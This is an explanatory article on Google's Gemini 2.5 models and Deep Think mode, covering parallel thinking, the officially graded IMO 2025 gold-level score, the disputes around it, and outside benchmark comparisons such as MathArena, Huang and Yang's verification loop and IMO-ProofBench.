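# Gemini 2.5 and Deep Think: parallel thinking, the IMO 2025 gold medal and the delayed model card

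## What Google released in 2025 and how it says the models think

Gemini 2.5 is a family of large language models that Google released in stages from March 2025. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The Gemini 2.5 models are thinking models, meaning Google trained them to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Deep Think is a slower mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable model in the family, that develops several lines of reasoning at once. It drew wide attention in July 2025, when a specially trained version met the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 35 of 42 points. The IMO is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six hard problems.

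Nearly everything public about how these models work comes from Google's technical report, model card and a few blog posts. These sources are consistent with one another and cover Deep Think only briefly.

### The releases

Google began the Gemini 2.5 series on March 25, 2025 with an experimental version of 2.5 Pro. Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced it in *Gemini 2.5* for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and said that the company would build thinking into all its models from then on.

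Google announced Deep Think in May at I/O, its developer conference. In its *Gemini 2.5* update that month, the company said it wanted more time for safety evaluations and would first offer the mode to trusted testers. Google's Gemini Team (2025) wrote in the technical report, also titled *Gemini 2.5*, that those testers and some "advanced users" received it in June. Google made the ordinary 2.5 Pro generally available on June 17, which Doshi (2025) presented in *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* as the next step for the family. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, described this release as identical to the June 5 preview.

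Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the Olympiad result on July 21 and introduced the IMO version of Deep Think in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. On August 1, Google released a faster version in its Gemini app for subscribers to AI Ultra, which cost $250 a month according to Engadget's *Google rolls out its most powerful Gemini model yet*.

People, including some at Google, almost immediately confused the Deep Think model released in the app with the one that won the IMO gold medal. Willison (2025), a software developer who keeps a public log of AI releases, recorded a launch message in which Google's Logan Kilpatrick said that the model "that won the IMO Gold Medal" was now in the app. Kilpatrick then corrected himself, saying that subscribers were getting a variation of that model that was faster and better suited to daily use. Google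 made the same distinction in its launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, and added that a small group of mathematicians and academics would get the IMO version.

| | I/O version | IMO version | App version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public debut | Announced May 2025, with testers from June | July 21, 2025 | August 1, 2025 |
| Who could use it | Trusted testers and some advanced users | A small group of mathematicians and academics | AI Ultra subscribers, with a fixed number of prompts a day |
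| Speed | Not stated | Hours on a complex problem | Faster, for everyday use |
| Level at IMO 2025 | None reported | Gold, graded by the contest's coordinators | Bronze, by Google's internal evaluation |

Google has not said whether the app version is the same network as the IMO version running for less time or a separately trained one. It describes their training in almost the same words. Both received extra training on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving, and Google gave both "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems". This could mean that the models trained on the solutions or that they could consult them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists the corpus under training data, which suggests that they trained on it. For the contest, Luong and Lockhart also report that the team put general hints about IMO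 problems into the model's instructions. The specialized training took about a week, according to the notes to Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*, an interview with Yi Tay, who helped lead the training.

A model card summarizes a model's training, test results, known limits and safety checks, usually in a few pages, while a technical report goes further into methods. Google published the card for the app version on the day of release, which it had not done for the experimental 2.5 Pro in March.

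In September, Lin and Cheng (2025) reported on another advanced version of Deep Think in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* and called the app version "lightweight" by comparison. On December 4, Google replaced the app version with a successor, which Doshi (2025) described in equally general terms in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*. A score for "Deep Think" therefore means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

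### Thinking

Earlier Gemini models started answering as soon as they had read the question, which limited how much computation a hard question could receive. Each new token takes one forward pass, a single run through the network, so a model that answers in a few words uses only a few passes. A thinking model first generates a long stretch of working, which it can draw on when it writes the answer. The Gemini Team says this stage can take up to tens of thousands of forward passes.

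The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure assigns the attempt a reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For Gemini 2.5, Google used more computation for this stage and focused on two sources of reward. Verifiable rewards come from a mechanical check, such as comparing a number with the known answer or running a program against tests. Model-based rewards come from another model's judgment of the output, which extends the method to work that no simple program can check. The technical report describes these rewards for Gemini's later training as a whole and does not describe a separate method for training the models to think. One limitation of reinforcement learning is that a reward based only on the final answer is the same for sound reasoning as for a lucky guess.

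By default, the model decides how long to think, but developers can set a thinking budget, which caps the tokens it can use before answering. This lets them trade accuracy against cost and delay. Google introduced budgets with the smaller 2.5 Flash and extended them to 2.5 Pro in May. On Flash-Lite, the cheapest 2.5 model, thinking is off unless a developer turns it on.

The Gemini Team varied the thinking budget and found that accuracy rose with it on competition mathematics, competition programming and graduate-level science questions. This is the best evidence in the report that thinking itself helps, because little else changed in the experiment.

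Scores rose more between generations, but thinking doesn't account for the whole gain. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with whole-number answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0%. The technical report also describes a considerable gain from pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, before any reinforcement learning. It lists better data filtering and changes to the network's design as well. Kavukcuoglu likewise credited a "significantly enhanced base model" alongside the later training. The smaller models give a rough sense of how much scores can change without thinking. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 14.7% on the same examination, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the report classes as a non-thinking model, scored 29.7%. The published numbers don't show how much of the Pro models' gain came from thinking.

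### Parallel thinking

Ordinary thinking runs in one line. If the model commits early to a bad approach, it has to notice the mistake and back out, and it may use up its budget first. Parallel thinking starts several lines and compares them. Put together, Google's descriptions of Deep Think give this sequence:

1. The model produces several hypotheses, or candidate approaches, at the same time.
2. It critiques them.
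3. It revises some of them or combines ideas from different ones, possibly more than once.
4. It gives a single final answer.

The critique comes from the technical report, and the revision and combination come from the August launch post. Researchers elsewhere use the term "parallel thinking" more loosely. *ParallelMuse* (2025), a paper on agents that search for information, divides it into two stages, sampling a range of reasoning paths and then generating an answer from them. Google's account fits that outline and mainly adds the reworking of ideas along the way.

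Google also extended the time Deep Think spends thinking before it answers, and developed further reinforcement learning to "encourage the model to make use of these extended reasoning paths". The extra training is presumably needed because a model that has practiced only single lines of reasoning has never had to weigh one draft against another. Google has not explained whether the training rewards only the quality of the final answer or also useful intermediate behavior, such as generating a wide range of hypotheses or catching an error in one of them.

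### Why selection matters

If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten and makes 32 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^32, or about 3%. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore about 97%.

The user receives only one answer, so this improvement depends on choosing a correct one from the 32. Picking one at random would give a 10% chance of success, the same as a single attempt, while using 32 times the compute.

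When correct attempts are rare, success depends heavily on how well the system rejects wrong ones. Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits a random solution from those that pass. Of the 32 attempts, about 3 are correct and 29 wrong, so roughly as many wrong solutions pass as correct ones, and the system succeeds about half the time. If the checker passes only 1% of wrong solutions, the success rate rises to about 88%.

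Pass@1 and best-of-32 are two common ways of reporting test results. Pass@1 scores one attempt per problem, with no choosing among attempts. In the version of best-of-32 that the independent testing site MathArena used for the 2025 Olympiad, the model makes 32 attempts at each problem and picks one for grading. This is stricter than counting a problem as solved if any of the 32 attempts is right, because the model may pick a wrong one.

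Google DeepMind reports Deep Think's Olympiad result for the app version as pass@1, which is accurate in the sense that the system submitted one answer per problem. But each answer may rest on several internal attempts, and the technical report's rules for a "single attempt" score on the ordinary models forbid this kind of parallel computation. Readers can therefore learn very little from the pass@1 label about how much computation went into each answer.

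The simplest way to choose among many generated solutions is voting, which means submitting the most common final answer. This can work even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. In the example above, three votes for the right number may be enough if the other 29 attempts give nearly 29 different numbers. But if a fifth of the attempts make the same mistake, that wrong answer gets about six votes and usually wins.

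Voting has a deeper problem with proofs, because counting final answers cannot distinguish a valid argument from a guess or a faulty step that leads to the same correct number. Many Olympiad problems ask only for a proof, so there is no final answer to count. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) therefore built separate tests for short answers and proofs in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.2% of the short-answer problems right but earned only 17.6% of the points on the advanced proof problems. The two sets contain different problems, and the proof set is generally harder, so the gap does not measure how often a right answer comes from a bad argument. It suggests, though, that a system tuned to produce right answers may still be far from producing acceptable proofs.

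The assumption of independence is also doubtful. All 32 attempts come from the same network, so if one attempt lacks the key idea for a problem, the others may lack it too. Suppose a model has no chance on half the problems in a set and a 20% chance per attempt on the other half. Its average success rate on one attempt is still 10%, but the probability that 32 attempts at a randomly chosen problem include a correct one falls from 97% to about 50%. In the extreme case, where the model solves a tenth of the problems every time and the rest never, the extra attempts add nothing.

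None of these figures is an estimate for Deep Think. Its lines of reasoning may influence one another, in which case they are not independent. This could help, since a useful step in one line might lead another to a solution that no line would have reached alone. It could also hurt if a persuasive error spreads. Google has not disclosed the details that determine which effect is larger.

### What Google has not published

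Four parts of the design are missing from Google's accounts:

- The number of parallel paths, and whether it is fixed or varies with the difficulty of the problem.
- How the paths exchange information. They might share partial work as they go, or the system might compare only finished drafts.
- How the system arrives at the final answer. A vote, a separate judging step and a merged rewrite would all fit Google's description.
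- How much computation an answer takes, in the app or at the Olympiad.

Several published descriptions suggest how Deep Think might work, but none supplies the missing algorithm. ETCentric's *Google Intros Deep Think Reasoning Model for AI Ultra Subs* relays TechCrunch's description of the app version, in which multiple AI agents work on a question in parallel. Google's August launch post does not mention agents. Lin and Cheng do, but for the programming contest, where several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then improved their solutions in light of all the attempts. A proof written in ordinary language can't be tested this way, so the procedure does not carry over directly to the IMO version. Willison, in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, thought the approach sounded a little like an existing open-source plugin, a reasonable comparison but one made from outside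 Google. The Latent Space interview notes are closer to the source and mention majority voting and judging by language models, but only in a general discussion of why repeated sampling helps. They do not say that Deep Think uses either method.

Google's research papers from February 2026 give more detail about later systems. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes work with an internal version of Deep Think that explores several branches of a proof simultaneously. The researchers added a long chain of verification calls at the end, and human experts checked the results. The paper does not give the number of branches or the rule for choosing among them. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Aletheia, a mathematics agent in which one component generates a solution and another looks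 for flaws. The agent then accepts the solution, revises it or starts again. Aletheia is a separate system built on top of Deep Think, so its loop does not show how Deep Think works internally.

*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) plots scores on Olympiad-level proofs against the computation used per answer, for the July 2025 and January 2026 versions of Deep Think. Both curves climb steadily on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation rather than adding a fixed amount. This makes the missing computation figures for the Olympiad and the app matter more. The IMO version took hours and the app version is much quicker, and without those figures nobody outside Google can tell how much of the gap between gold and bronze came from the model and how much from the time it had.

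## The officially graded result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

### The contest and the score

Contestants at the IMO sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. A complete proof earns seven points, so a perfect score is 42. A correct final answer without an argument earns little or nothing.

The IMO's *Results* page lists 630 contestants from 110 countries and 72 gold medals for 2025. An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), instead gives 641 students from 112 countries, and Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* gives 67 gold medals.

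The score needed for a gold medal depends on how all the contestants do. Under the rules collected in *IMO medal boundaries*, at most half of them receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3. In 2025 the gold boundary was 35 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions, and no year since 1995 had a higher one. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, counted 45 gold medalists with exactly that score.

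The IMO version of Deep Think also scored 35 points, with full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and none on Problem 6. Luong and Lockhart report that it worked from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English within the 4.5-hour limit. It had no tools or internet access.

Google's entry the year before had scored 28, one point short of gold. It combined two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which wrote proofs in formal languages that a computer can check step by step. People first had to translate the problems into these languages by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Google DeepMind (2024) said formal languages were attractive because models working in natural language can produce reasoning steps that are plausible but wrong. In 2025, Google switched to English, which removed the need for translation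 but also the automatic check, so human readers had to verify the proofs.

### What the coordinators certified

Those readers were the IMO's coordinators, who grade the contest. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen (2025), a coordinator in both years, writes that each problem has a marking scheme, set before the exam, for awarding partial credit. According to Luong and Lockhart, coordinators graded Gemini's answers by the same criteria as students' answers. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said that graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

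This certification covers only the proofs. In a note at the foot of Google's announcement, Luong and Lockhart write that the IMO confirmed the answers as complete and correct, but that its review "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model". Dolinar said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the IMO could not validate the methods, including the amount of computation. Free Malaysia Today adds that the organizers could not verify whether people had been involved. The claims that the system kept to the time limit and had no tools or human help therefore rest on Google's word, but anyone can check the proofs, which Google published.

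One IMO grader, who blogs as sragavan99 (2025), objected even to the phrase "officially graded". In *IMO 2025*, the grader described companies approaching graders with laptops and asking them to mark solutions on the spot, and argued that an outside arbiter should set and publish the conditions for such tests. Dolinar's statement is good evidence that the IMO stood behind Google's score, but the blog post suggests that the arrangements for AI entries in general were looser than the word "certified" implies.

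### The training and the hints

Google had prepared this model for the contest with theorem-proving training, the curated corpus and the general hints in its instructions. The older formal systems may have helped too. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* cites a Google representative as saying that AlphaProof generated training data for Deep Think.

The training is easy to defend, because students who reach the IMO have usually spent years on old problems, often with coaches. The hints are harder to defend, because the model had them during the exam, when students may not consult notes, and Google has not published their wording. Even general advice can help a lot on the right problem. For example, "Look for an induction" would point to the shortest known solution to Problem 1.

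The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that Vinay Ramasesh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said a Deep Think system without the IMO material or the IMO-specific instructions reaches the same score. If so, the hints made no difference to the medal. The article mentions no published proofs or outside grading for that run, so his claim is much weaker evidence than the official result. It also doesn't show how much the theorem-proving training contributed.

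The amount of searching a model can do is a larger problem for the comparison with students. Scientific American likens best-of-n selection to several students working separately and then submitting only the best attempt. Parallel thinking may give Deep Think a similar advantage, though its size is unknown. Equal time limits also do little to make the comparison fair, because a model can use more computers. The score is good evidence that the system could solve these five problems, but it doesn't show that the system is as able as a student who also scored 35.

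### OpenAI's result in the same week

OpenAI announced its own result on Saturday, July 19, two days before Google. Its experimental language model had solved the same five problems and scored the same 35 points. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet and wrote its proofs in natural language. Google described much the same conditions.

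OpenAI instead had three former IMO medalists mark its model's proofs independently, and they agreed on the scores. *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* (Jackson, 2025) reports an objection from Google's Thang Luong that OpenAI had not used the IMO's official marking guidelines. The guidelines matter less for a complete proof, because they mainly determine partial credit. But both models scored exactly at the gold cutoff, so losing a single point for a small gap in a proof would have meant silver.

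OpenAI also published its proofs. Epoch AI, in its evaluation of Deep Think, found them quite similar to Google's on most problems. The exception was Problem 2, a geometry problem, where OpenAI's model worked entirely in coordinates and Google's relied more on abstract geometric arguments. A third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs.

OpenAI was not an official entrant. Its researcher Noam Brown said the IMO had invited the company about two months earlier to take part in a version using Lean, a formal language. He said OpenAI had declined because it was working on natural language, and that nobody had offered it a natural-language option.

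The two companies also disagreed about when they were free to announce their results. Willison quotes Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as saying that Google had respected the IMO Board's original request for all labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Willison also quotes Brown, who said that a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. Jackson found accounts of a longer waiting period of a week or ten days for official entrants. Google published on the Monday, with permission according to Hassabis. Hassabis's and Brown's accounts could both be true if the IMO made different requests of official entrants and of OpenAI.

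A committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics discussed the "immense backlash" at the IMO over AI companies, according to IOI's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025). The complaints were about poor transparency, short notice and attention taken away from the students.

### Problem 1: covering a triangle with lines

Problem 1 concerns the points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b at most n + 1, which form a triangle with n points on each side. Exactly n different lines must cover all the points. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. Contestants must find every possible number of sunny lines for each n from 3 upward.

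The answer is 0, 1 or 3. The proof in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) goes as follows.

1. **The lines that are not sunny must lie at the edges.** Suppose the covering has v vertical lines. The column x = a contains n + 1 − a points. If its own vertical line is missing, the n − v non-vertical lines must cover those points, and each of them covers at most one. So n + 1 − a is at most n − v, which means that a is at least v + 1. The first v columns must therefore all have their own lines, and these account for all the vertical ones. The same argument works for the other two directions.
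2. **Removing those lines leaves a smaller triangle.** If k lines are sunny, the other n − k strip layers off the edges and leave a triangle with k points on each side. The k sunny lines must cover it alone. Conversely, any such covering extends to the full triangle when diagonal lines are added back.
3. **A large triangle has too many edge points.** For k of 3 or more, the smaller triangle has 3k − 3 points on its boundary. A sunny line never runs along a side, so it meets the boundary in at most two places, and k sunny lines cover at most 2k of those points. Hence 3k − 3 is at most 2k, and k is at most 3.
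4. **The small cases finish the proof.** With k = 0 there is nothing left to cover, and with k = 1 a single sunny line covers the one remaining point. With k = 2 there are three points, and the line through any two of them is not sunny, so two sunny lines cannot cover them all. With k = 3 the lines y = x, 2x + y = 5 and x + 2y = 5 cover all six points.

Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025) contain a shorter solution that uses the same count. Chen applies it to the original triangle and finds that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side. Deleting that line leaves a triangle one size smaller with the same number of sunny lines, and repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3.

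*We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, notes that a person can see at a glance that removing a side leaves a similar triangle, whereas Google's and OpenAI's models both took paragraphs of algebra to establish it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, attributes this to weak spatial intuition and guesses that the models made up for it with more thinking time. Gemini's longer argument does prove something slightly stronger, because it shows exactly where every line that is not sunny has to go.

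### Problem 6: a better pattern than the diagonal

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid of squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles may differ in size but may not overlap.

The obvious arrangement leaves the diagonal uncovered. The first and last rows then need one strip each, and the other 2,023 rows need two, one on either side of the uncovered square, for a total of 4,048 tiles. Taller tiles can't reduce this total, because any rectangle containing two of the 4,048 squares directly beside the diagonal would also contain a diagonal square.

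The true minimum is 2,112, a little over half as many. The saving comes from staggering the gaps so that large square tiles fit between them. A 4 by 4 grid shows the idea, with each letter marking one tile and each dot an uncovered square:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

This uses five tiles, while the diagonal arrangement would need six. The pattern extends to any grid whose side is a square number, and 2025 is 45 squared. The 2025 × 2025 version has 44 × 44 = 1,936 square tiles, each 45 by 45, and 176 rectangles around the edge, or 2,112 tiles in total. Chen writes the same answer as 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3.

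Besides finding this pattern, a contestant must prove that no other placement of the gaps allows fewer tiles, and there are far too many placements to check one at a time. Willison notes that only 6 of the 630 students earned full marks and 55 earned partial marks, so the other 569 scored zero. Epoch AI infers from the scores that no language model found even the correct number of tiles, 2,112.

### How much the 2025 paper could measure

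Epoch AI's main criticism is that the exam had five fairly approachable problems, one extremely hard one and nothing in between. Epoch AI relies on Chen's difficulty scale, on which 25 is medium for an IMO problem and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | Count the possible sunny lines | 5 |
| 2 | Geometry | Prove that a line touches a circle | 20 |
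| 3 | Number theory | Bound functions that obey a divisibility rule | 25 |
| 4 | Number theory | Find the starting values of a sequence built from divisors | 15 |
| 5 | Algebra | Decide who can win a number game | 15 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | Find the fewest tiles | 50 |

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 paper had at least five problems with a difficulty rating of 25 or below, which was true of only one other paper since 2000. A system that could solve only problems somewhat harder than medium would therefore have scored 35, the same as one that could solve problems just short of brutal.

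The five solved problems were also not clearly harder than those AI had solved before. Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof had solved one rated 40, which only 1% of contestants fully solved. By contrast, at least 16% of students solved each of the five 2025 problems. The rise from 28 points to 35 is therefore poor evidence of progress on hard problems, but better evidence of progress in speed and in working without translation.

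A weakness of this argument, evident in Epoch AI's own account of Problem 1, is that the ratings measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 has the lowest rating on the paper, yet no publicly available model solved it in MathArena's test. The five problems may therefore have been harder for a language model than their ratings suggest.

Epoch AI credits the experimental models with reliability. Each had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a field where no program could check the work. That is impressive, but five problems are a small sample. A system with an 80% chance of completely proving each one would get all five right about a third of the time.

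### AI systems at the 2026 contest

At the next IMO, in Shanghai in July 2026, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), each scored the full 42 marks, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. Seven of the 666 students did the same. The conditions for AI entries were clearer than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit within a set time, and Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention.

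NVIDIA entered a system built from openly released models, which scored 30, one point above the gold boundary. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in the kind of detail that Google has withheld about Deep Think. The system made 384 attempts at each problem in the first round of its search. The full run generated about 2.31 billion tokens and used 4,800 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialized chip running for an hour). These figures show how much computation can fit inside a 4.5-hour limit, though they can't be applied to Google's system.

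The NVIDIA entry also shows why outside grading matters. The system's own checker and a separate panel of models that graded the proofs afterward both scored it at roughly 32 points. Those totals exceeded the official score only because the models gave more credit to flawed proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each from the official graders. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models shared a weakness in detecting such flaws.

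Released models also did well, though without official grades. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported full marks from four AI models, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter test of five models, in which other models audited the proofs and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem, both in Anthropic's coding agent and in AutoFyn. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 runs with those two kinds of agent.

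## What outside tests and controlled comparisons found

The Olympiad grade covers one attempt at six problems by a model that few people could use. Other tests from 2025 used many more problems, and several included the app version or ordinary 2.5 Pro for comparison.

### The app version against 2.5 Pro

In the model card for the app version, Google DeepMind compared it with 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.

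| Test | Content | 2.5 Pro | App version | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Six Olympiad proofs | 31.6% | 60.7% | 16.7% | 21.4% |
| AIME 2025 | Contest problems with whole-number answers | 88.0% | 99.2% | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert-level questions in dozens of subjects | 21.6% | 34.8% | 20.3% | 25.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 74.2% | 87.6% | 72.0% | 79.0% |

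The app version came first on all four tests. The AIME gain says the least, because 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum.

The Olympiad gain is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Deep Think's score of 60.7% is 25.5 points out of 42, above the 19 needed for bronze. Google computed that score as pass@1, which does not count internal attempts, while MathArena computed the other three models' scores using best-of-32. The grading was also separate, so the gap of 29 percentage points over 2.5 Pro reflects more than the difference between the two models.

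In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge its own 32 proofs for each problem in a knockout tournament, choosing the better of two until one was left. They ran this four times, and two human judges graded each winning proof without knowing which model had written it. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3 points. It earned 5 of the 7 points on Problem 3, between 3 and 4 on each of Problems 4 and 5, and none on Problems 2 and 6.

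One judge also skimmed some of the raw proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the tournament. If that is roughly right, choosing among finished proofs at least tripled 2.5 Pro's score, because the model could often recognize a better proof even though it rarely wrote a good one.

### Huang and Yang's checking loop

A tournament can only pick from the proofs it has. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, two researchers outside Google, instead had the model find and repair its own mistakes. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used ordinary 2.5 Pro with no web search, code or other tools. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, under different instructions:

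1. **Solve.** The model writes a proof. The instructions put rigor ahead of reaching an answer and tell it to give partial results if it can't finish.
2. **Self-improve.** The model reviews and extends its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens on thinking per request, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. This step gives it a second allowance.
3. **Verify.** Acting as a strict grader, the model goes through the proof line by line and lists its faults without fixing them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a claim may be true but needs more support.
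4. **Review the list.** In this optional step, the model removes complaints that turn out to be mistaken.
5. **Correct.** The model revises the proof and returns to step 3.
6. **Accept or reject.** The system accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times. It gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

The checks are repeated because the checker sometimes misses errors. If it missed a particular error 30% of the time and each check were independent, the error would pass five checks only about 0.2% of the time. But the same model does every check, so an error it consistently misses could pass all five.

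With this loop, 2.5 Pro solved Problems 1 to 5. Grok 4 and GPT-5 did the same; their best-of-32 baselines were 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. In the first experiments, 2.5 Pro received hints to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else and still got solutions, though this took more computation.

All three models failed Problem 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the obvious arrangement with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no arrangement uses fewer. The proof relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares in its rows. The better pattern saves tiles by placing some of them to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's.

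Huang and Yang give their score as about 85.7%, or 36 points out of 42. Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, or 83.3%, so the figure seems to include one point of partial credit for Problem 6. They assigned the score themselves, which makes it weaker evidence than the coordinators' grade for Deep Think. Their main evidence for it is the proofs, which they published word for word, so anyone with the necessary mathematics can check it.

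MathArena then tried the published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. Huang and Yang report that 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop, enough for third place among 434 human participants, and 57.7% without it, enough for 92nd. A later MathArena paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), describes the 2.5 Pro entry without the loop as a best-of-32 baseline, so the loop probably beat a system that already chose among 32 proofs. MathArena's own experts wrote the marking schemes and graded the answers.

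These comparisons are good evidence that checking and revision help, because the underlying model was the same with and without the loop. However, they do not isolate the effect of checking, since the loop also gave the model stricter instructions and more time to think, and neither comparison held total computation equal. In a later rerun, Luong and colleagues allowed up to 30 rounds of checking and fixing per attempt and up to 100 parallel attempts per problem.

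These results also show little about how Deep Think works, because two quite different methods could solve the same five problems. Both systems critique and revise, but Huang and Yang sent an unchanged model a series of separate requests, while Google trained Deep Think specially.

### The same proofs for all four systems

Luong and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, provide the most direct comparison. Their benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, has an advanced set of 30 problems, and human experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. IMO medalists wrote 18 of the problems for the benchmark. Six are altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems, and six come unchanged from the 2025 US national olympiad (USAMO).

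| System | New problems | Altered IMO 2024 | USAMO 2025 | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro | 15.9% | 7.1% | 33.3% | 17.6% |
| 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's loop | 17.5% | 19.1% | 52.4% | 24.8% |
| App version | 31.7% | 40.5% | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| IMO version | 61.1% | 76.2% | 69.0% | 65.7% |

The loop helped much less here than at the 2025 IMO. On the new problems, it raised 2.5 Pro's total from 20 points to 22 out of a possible 126. Nearly all of its gain came from the 12 problems based on public contests. That may be partly because the model had seen similar problems, but difficulty is a likelier reason, since the 2025 IMO problems were also new to 2.5 Pro. Checking can repair a proof with a sound central idea, but it helps less when the model never finds one.

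Both versions of Deep Think did better than the loop overall, and the IMO version scored far higher than the app version. The gap between the two was much smaller on the benchmark's 30 easier problems, where the IMO version scored 89.0% and the app version 83.8%. The app version beat 2.5 Pro by 20 percentage points on the advanced proofs but by less than 4 on a separate set of 400 short-answer problems, where it scored 71.8% and the IMO version 80.0%.

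Parallel thinking depends heavily on rejecting bad proofs. Luong and colleagues tested this skill by having each model sort 1,000 graded solutions into four levels of quality. The IMO version chose the right level 50.2% of the time, the app version 52.5% and 2.5 Pro 44.3%. The IMO version's mistakes were slightly smaller on average. Its large lead in writing proofs therefore probably comes more from finding better arguments, or from having more time, than from judging them better.

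The main weakness of this evidence is that Google's team used the benchmark to guide development of the IMO version, testing about 170 internal systems on the advanced set. When a team tries that many systems on one test, the version it keeps is likely to do somewhat better there than on fresh problems of the same difficulty. Luong and colleagues argue against overfitting by noting that the IMO version scored nearly as well on the new problems as on the USAMO ones. This is good evidence against memorization of contest problems, but the team also had the new problems during development. Selection among many systems probably can't explain the whole 28-point gap between the two versions, though the gap's exact size is uncertain.

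### Epoch AI's tests of the app version

Google also commissioned an evaluation from Epoch AI, which kept editorial control over what it published. Epoch AI used the version available to subscribers, which could run code and search the web.

Much of Epoch AI's testing of Deep Think used FrontierMath, its own benchmark of 350 problems that range from advanced undergraduate mathematics to early-career research. Deep Think scored 29% on Tiers 1–3, which contain 300 of the problems, and 10% on the 50 harder problems in Tier 4, both records at the time. Four people entered the problems into the app by hand, and Deep Think gave no response to nine of them even after ten tries. Epoch AI also accepted some correct answers in the wrong format, which added about three percentage points to the Tiers 1–3 score and two to the Tier 4 score.

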